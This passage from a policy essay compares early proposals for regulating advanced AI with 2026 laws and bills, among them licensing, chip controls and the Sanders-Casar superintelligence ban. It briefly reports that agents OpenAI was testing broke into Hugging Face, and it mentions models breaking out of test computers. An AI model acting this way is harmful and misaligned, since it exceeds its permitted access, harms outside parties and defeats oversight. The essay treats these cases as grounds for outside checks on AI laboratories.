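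Hibbard's inspectors would have checked a design against a value that the law prescribed, whereas the new department would write its own safety standards after Congress had voted. This avoids putting a bad theory into a statute, but Congress would have to approve a licence without knowing what an applicant must prove. If the department never found a convincing standard, the pause would have no obvious end.

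The rules in force are weaker than a requirement to get permission. In Europe, a developer can train and release a model without a licence, though the European Commission can restrict the model afterwards. In June 2026, President Trump created a process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary.

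The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Work could continue unless the Secretary intervened, whereas under a licensing law it could not proceed without official approval. In a soft takeoff the difference might only be some delay and paperwork, but in a hard takeoff the Secretary might not learn of the risk in time to suspend the work.

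### Evaluators inside laboratories

Hibbard wanted inspectors inside the design teams of licensed projects, with the power to reject a design. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would also work inside the laboratories, but the companies made this promise voluntarily and could withdraw it.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*), but its staff are not stationed in developers' laboratories. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), or about one for each model in Epoch's 2025 count. The number of models has grown since then.

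The Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August, when it sent companies requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security and independent evaluations. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to more than thirty companies that had not published the required summaries. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August.

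### Controls on chips

Hibbard proposed that chips stop working in large, uninspected clusters, and that a government might ban open sales of the fastest ones. American export controls are closer to a sales ban, but they restrict foreign buyers and don't limit how many advanced chips a company in the United States can buy.

Even the limits on foreign buyers have varied with politics. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, enough for eight data centres of 100,000 chips each. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

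Chinese developers could also rent time on restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule about this on 16 November. Hibbard's certificate would have covered these rentals from the start, because it applied to the computer centre, wherever the customer was.

Members of Congress from both parties wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which had not passed by 1 December. One proposal they were considering, the Chip Security Act, concerns ways to verify where exported chips are. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify chip locations. A location check can reveal that a chip has been smuggled, but not what it is computing. Hibbard's lock was more ambitious because it had to detect how people were using the chips.

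In March 2026, Sanders also introduced a bill that would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would not affect existing centres.

### A government-run project

In Hibbard's strict version, only the government could develop powerful learning machines. No American law gives it such a monopoly. In November 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. A year later President Trump, in an order that also invoked the Manhattan Project, launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the Energy Department's computers and data for scientific AI.

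Hibbard's model was the same, but he wanted safe machines above all, while the commission wanted the United States to win a race. If the commission's programme ran alongside the companies' work, it would add a competitor instead of replacing the others. If racing is the main danger, that would be worse than either version of Hibbard's scheme.

### International inspectors

Hibbard suggested international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something similar for superintelligence, but no such body exists yet. The scientific panel on AI that the United Nations created in 2025 can only study and report.

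Politicians in Washington are divided over international agreements on AI. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the new department to seek them, and Representative Ro Khanna called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". That same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

In 2007, Hughes doubted that an inspector of AI research would have a "facility" to visit. The largest training runs now need such a facility. But an inspectorate would need access to military data centres as well as commercial ones, and neither the United States nor China has offered this access.

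### A ban

Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, goes further than Joy did in one respect, by specifying penalties for violators. It proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

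With such penalties, the definition matters far more than it did in the nanotechnology law of 2003. The summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system able to disempower humanity.

The bill's main definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. A machine that only matches people at many tasks would qualify, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already do. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, so the courts or the new department would have to decide which systems it covers. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That is a reasonable job for officials if the system is a capable office assistant, but much less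 reasonable if it is the kind of machine that Vinge and Yudkowsky feared.

The bill was still in committee in November, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto it.

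### Looking for signs of influence

| Instrument | Evidence about its origin | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | Export law limited computers by speed before 2003 | Possibly a shared source |
| **Licence** | Hibbard and Casar both compared AI with other regulated industries | Shared source, product safety |
| **Evaluators in laboratories** | No known link | Probably independent |
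| **Chip controls** | Hibbard adapted copyright hardware, while current rules extend older export controls | Probably independent |
| **Government project** | Hibbard and recent American officials both named the Manhattan Project | Shared source |
| **International inspectorate** | Hibbard and OpenAI's leaders both named the atomic energy agency | Shared source |
| **Ban** | Joy cited arms treaties, and Sanders and Casar compared their penalties with those for nuclear weapons | Shared source, arms control |

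None of the seven passes the test for influence. These judgments could change, because the people who drafted the rules may have read sources they did not cite. The judgments about evaluators and chip controls are the weakest, since they depend mostly on a lack of evidence.

Luke Muehlhauser is the most promising lead for a link between the early proposals and the later rules. He debated regulation with Hibbard in 2012 and read drafts of Altman's posts in 2015. In April 2023, when he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he published twelve tentative ideas for American AI policy, including security features on advanced chips and licences for large computing clusters and developers of frontier models. A month later Altman recommended licensing to Congress. None of this shows that Muehlhauser got any of these ideas from the 2003 draft or that a legislator got them from him.

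Sherman is a clearer case of continuity, since he put superhuman AI into a bill in 2003 and proposed amendments on AI "ambition" in 2026. However, his 2003 clause ordered research and discussion, which are not among the seven instruments. MIRI's draft treaty cites the 2013 race model, but the model supplied an argument for an agreement rather than the agreement's terms.

### The objections of 2001 to 2003

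Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that no law could be objectively verifiable in court and also guarantee a Friendly AI. The laws now in force impose duties that a court can verify, such as publishing a safety plan, testing a model and reporting incidents on time. They do not guarantee a Friendly AI, because a company can perform all of these duties and still build something dangerous.

He had also relied on the researchers at the leading projects to handle the danger. OpenAI was certainly a leading project, and in July 2026 agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a good reason to want someone outside OpenAI checking its work, though it does not prove that officials would have prevented the attack.

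The laws in force avoid the mannequin problem by leaving an AI's values to its developer. California and the EU do not require a machine to seek human happiness, and a developer can change its safety methods without waiting for a new statute. That flexibility also addresses Yudkowsky's fear that official approval would prevent a theory from being revised. However, a developer with a poor theory may write a poor safety plan.

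Some bills before Congress come closer to the compulsory features he expected. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Roll Call reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. In 2001 he predicted that legislators would see self-modification as a loophole and forbid it, and he was right about how some of them would think. He considered it a safety feature, but in a design that nobody has built, and the precaution looks sensible for present systems.

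In 2003, Yudkowsky denied that government workers could judge the safety of an AI design. Officials can avoid part of this difficulty by testing what a model does, much as Altman suggested in 2015. If a model helps with a biological weapon or breaks out of its test computer, the evaluator has evidence that it is unsafe, but if it does neither, it may be safe or the tests may have missed the conditions in which it misbehaves. Officials can therefore justify stopping a system more easily than approving one, and a licensing department would have to do both.

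Hibbard's prediction that frightened voters would demand regulation has held up well. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress in 2026. That figure overstates how many were thinking about dangerous machines, because the question included data centres, which people also dislike for their effect on electricity bills.

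The objection about rivals remains. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would start the pause immediately and direct the government to seek one. If China refused, Congress would have to decide whether the United States should continue the pause alone.
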